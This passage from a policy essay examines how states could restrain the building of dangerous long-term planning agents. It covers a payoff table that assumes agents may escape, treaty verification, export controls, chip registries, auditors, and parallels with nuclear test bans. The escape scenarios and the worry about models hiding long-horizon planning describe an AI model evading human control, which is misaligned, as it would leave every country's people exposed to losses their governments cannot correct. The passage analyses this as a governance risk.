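Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the United States could stop other countries from building dangerous LTPAs by restricting their access to the necessary resources or by signing treaties with them and verifying compliance. He also suggested export controls as an interim measure against countries with which reliable diplomatic solutions seemed hard to reach.

In March 2026, Cohen argued for international coordination because safer designs seem to be less capable. A government that limited its companies to those designs could expect to fall behind one that didn't.

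The strength of the temptation depends on what leaders believe about the risk. Suppose a country gains 10 if only it builds an LTPA and loses 10 if only its rival does. If either agent escapes, both countries lose 100 and neither gains anything. The table shows one country's expected result, assuming each agent is equally likely to escape, independently of the other.

| Chance that an agent escapes | Rival abstains: build | Rival abstains: don't build | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: don't build |
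| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +4.5 | 0 | −9.75 | −14.5 |
| 20% | −12 | 0 | −36 | −28 |

Leaders who put the risk at 20% would do best not to build, whatever their rival did. If leaders on both sides put it at 5%, each country would do better to build regardless of what the other did, but both would end up worse off than if neither had built. A treaty is most useful in the second case, where leaders take the danger seriously but would still accept it to avoid losing.

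The treaty could deter cheating even if inspectors missed some violations. Suppose a country that cheats gains 4.5 if nobody notices, but if its rival finds out, the rival builds a long-term planning agent too and both end up at −9.75. Cheating then benefits the country only if the chance of discovery is below about 32%. However, the rival has to find out before the country finishes its agent, or the rival's response will come too late.

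Export controls don't require the other country's consent. Ansari cites an assessment that American controls on advanced chips have been mostly successful despite some smuggling through third countries. He also cites a mathematical model in which overly strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival to develop its own industry. A chip registry depends on control over supply, which a rival industry would weaken. A country under export controls may also be less willing to admit inspectors.

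Countries are starting to coordinate these controls. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories of the declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. China has not signed, so the declaration places no limits on what China trains, though it may make it harder for China to obtain chips.

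*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on the two countries' past cooperation to study what they could check together, and argues that verification could widen the range of risks they can work on jointly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) offers a cruder option, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify it independently because advanced chip factories are few, large and expensive. But it would stop useful AI as well as agents that plan over long horizons, and the roughly 20 million existing leading chips would keep running.

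### Regulators with too little skill or too much power

A regulator can check a chip count with ordinary accountants and engineers, but judging whether a scoring model contains a hidden five-year forecast requires people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss advanced AI. Panellists said the government lacked the capacity to respond to more general and autonomous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026).

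One reply is that the regulator would have few companies to inspect and could borrow experts from independent evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This could increase the number of trained auditors. But auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them, so a regulator enforcing a ban should appoint its own.

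Scher warns that governments could also use the powers that make enforcement effective for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or spying on people. A chip with a remote off-switch would let whoever held the key shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI companies. Ansari expects many countries to refuse such chips for this reason, however well the technology works.

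Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large clusters, use methods that keep data confidential, and require several parties to approve any action taken through the hardware. These safeguards would protect most people who have a few chips, along with violators who run small hidden sites. As training becomes cheaper, governments will have to choose between missing more violations and monitoring many more people. Whistleblower programmes avoid much of this conflict because they don't require monitoring ordinary users.

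### The comparison with nuclear controls

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens a set of warnings about AI with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to look for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. That August, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

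Negotiators of an AI treaty could make a similar compromise, agreeing to limit the large data centres that satellites can see but not to let foreign inspectors read their companies' training code. Such a treaty would restrict how much computing anyone could use, whether for a long-term planner or a text predictor.

The comparison with nuclear controls works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips have both civilian and military uses, come from a few very expensive factories, and can be counted. Ansari compares a chip registry to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) accounts of nuclear material, and controls on chipmaking machines to controls on enrichment equipment. The nuclear example also shows that rival states will sometimes accept inspections when they fear the alternative.

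The comparison with uranium is much weaker for the models that the chips produce. Inspectors can test whether a uranium sample is suitable for a power station or a bomb, but they have no comparable test for whether a model plans over a day or over five years. Uranium also gives off radiation that border guards can detect. Stealing uranium reduces the amount left behind, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

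An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its limits as dangerous systems come to need less computing power, or find another way to identify them. Nuclear inspectors don't have to revise their rules every year in this way, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't keep falling.

Even in the nuclear case, the IAEA can detect a violation but can't force the country to stop. It reports suspected violations mainly to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build a dangerous LTPA, both have that veto. An AI treaty would need its own agreed response to violations, such as cutting off chip supplies, and the countries that control those supplies would have to be willing to carry it out.
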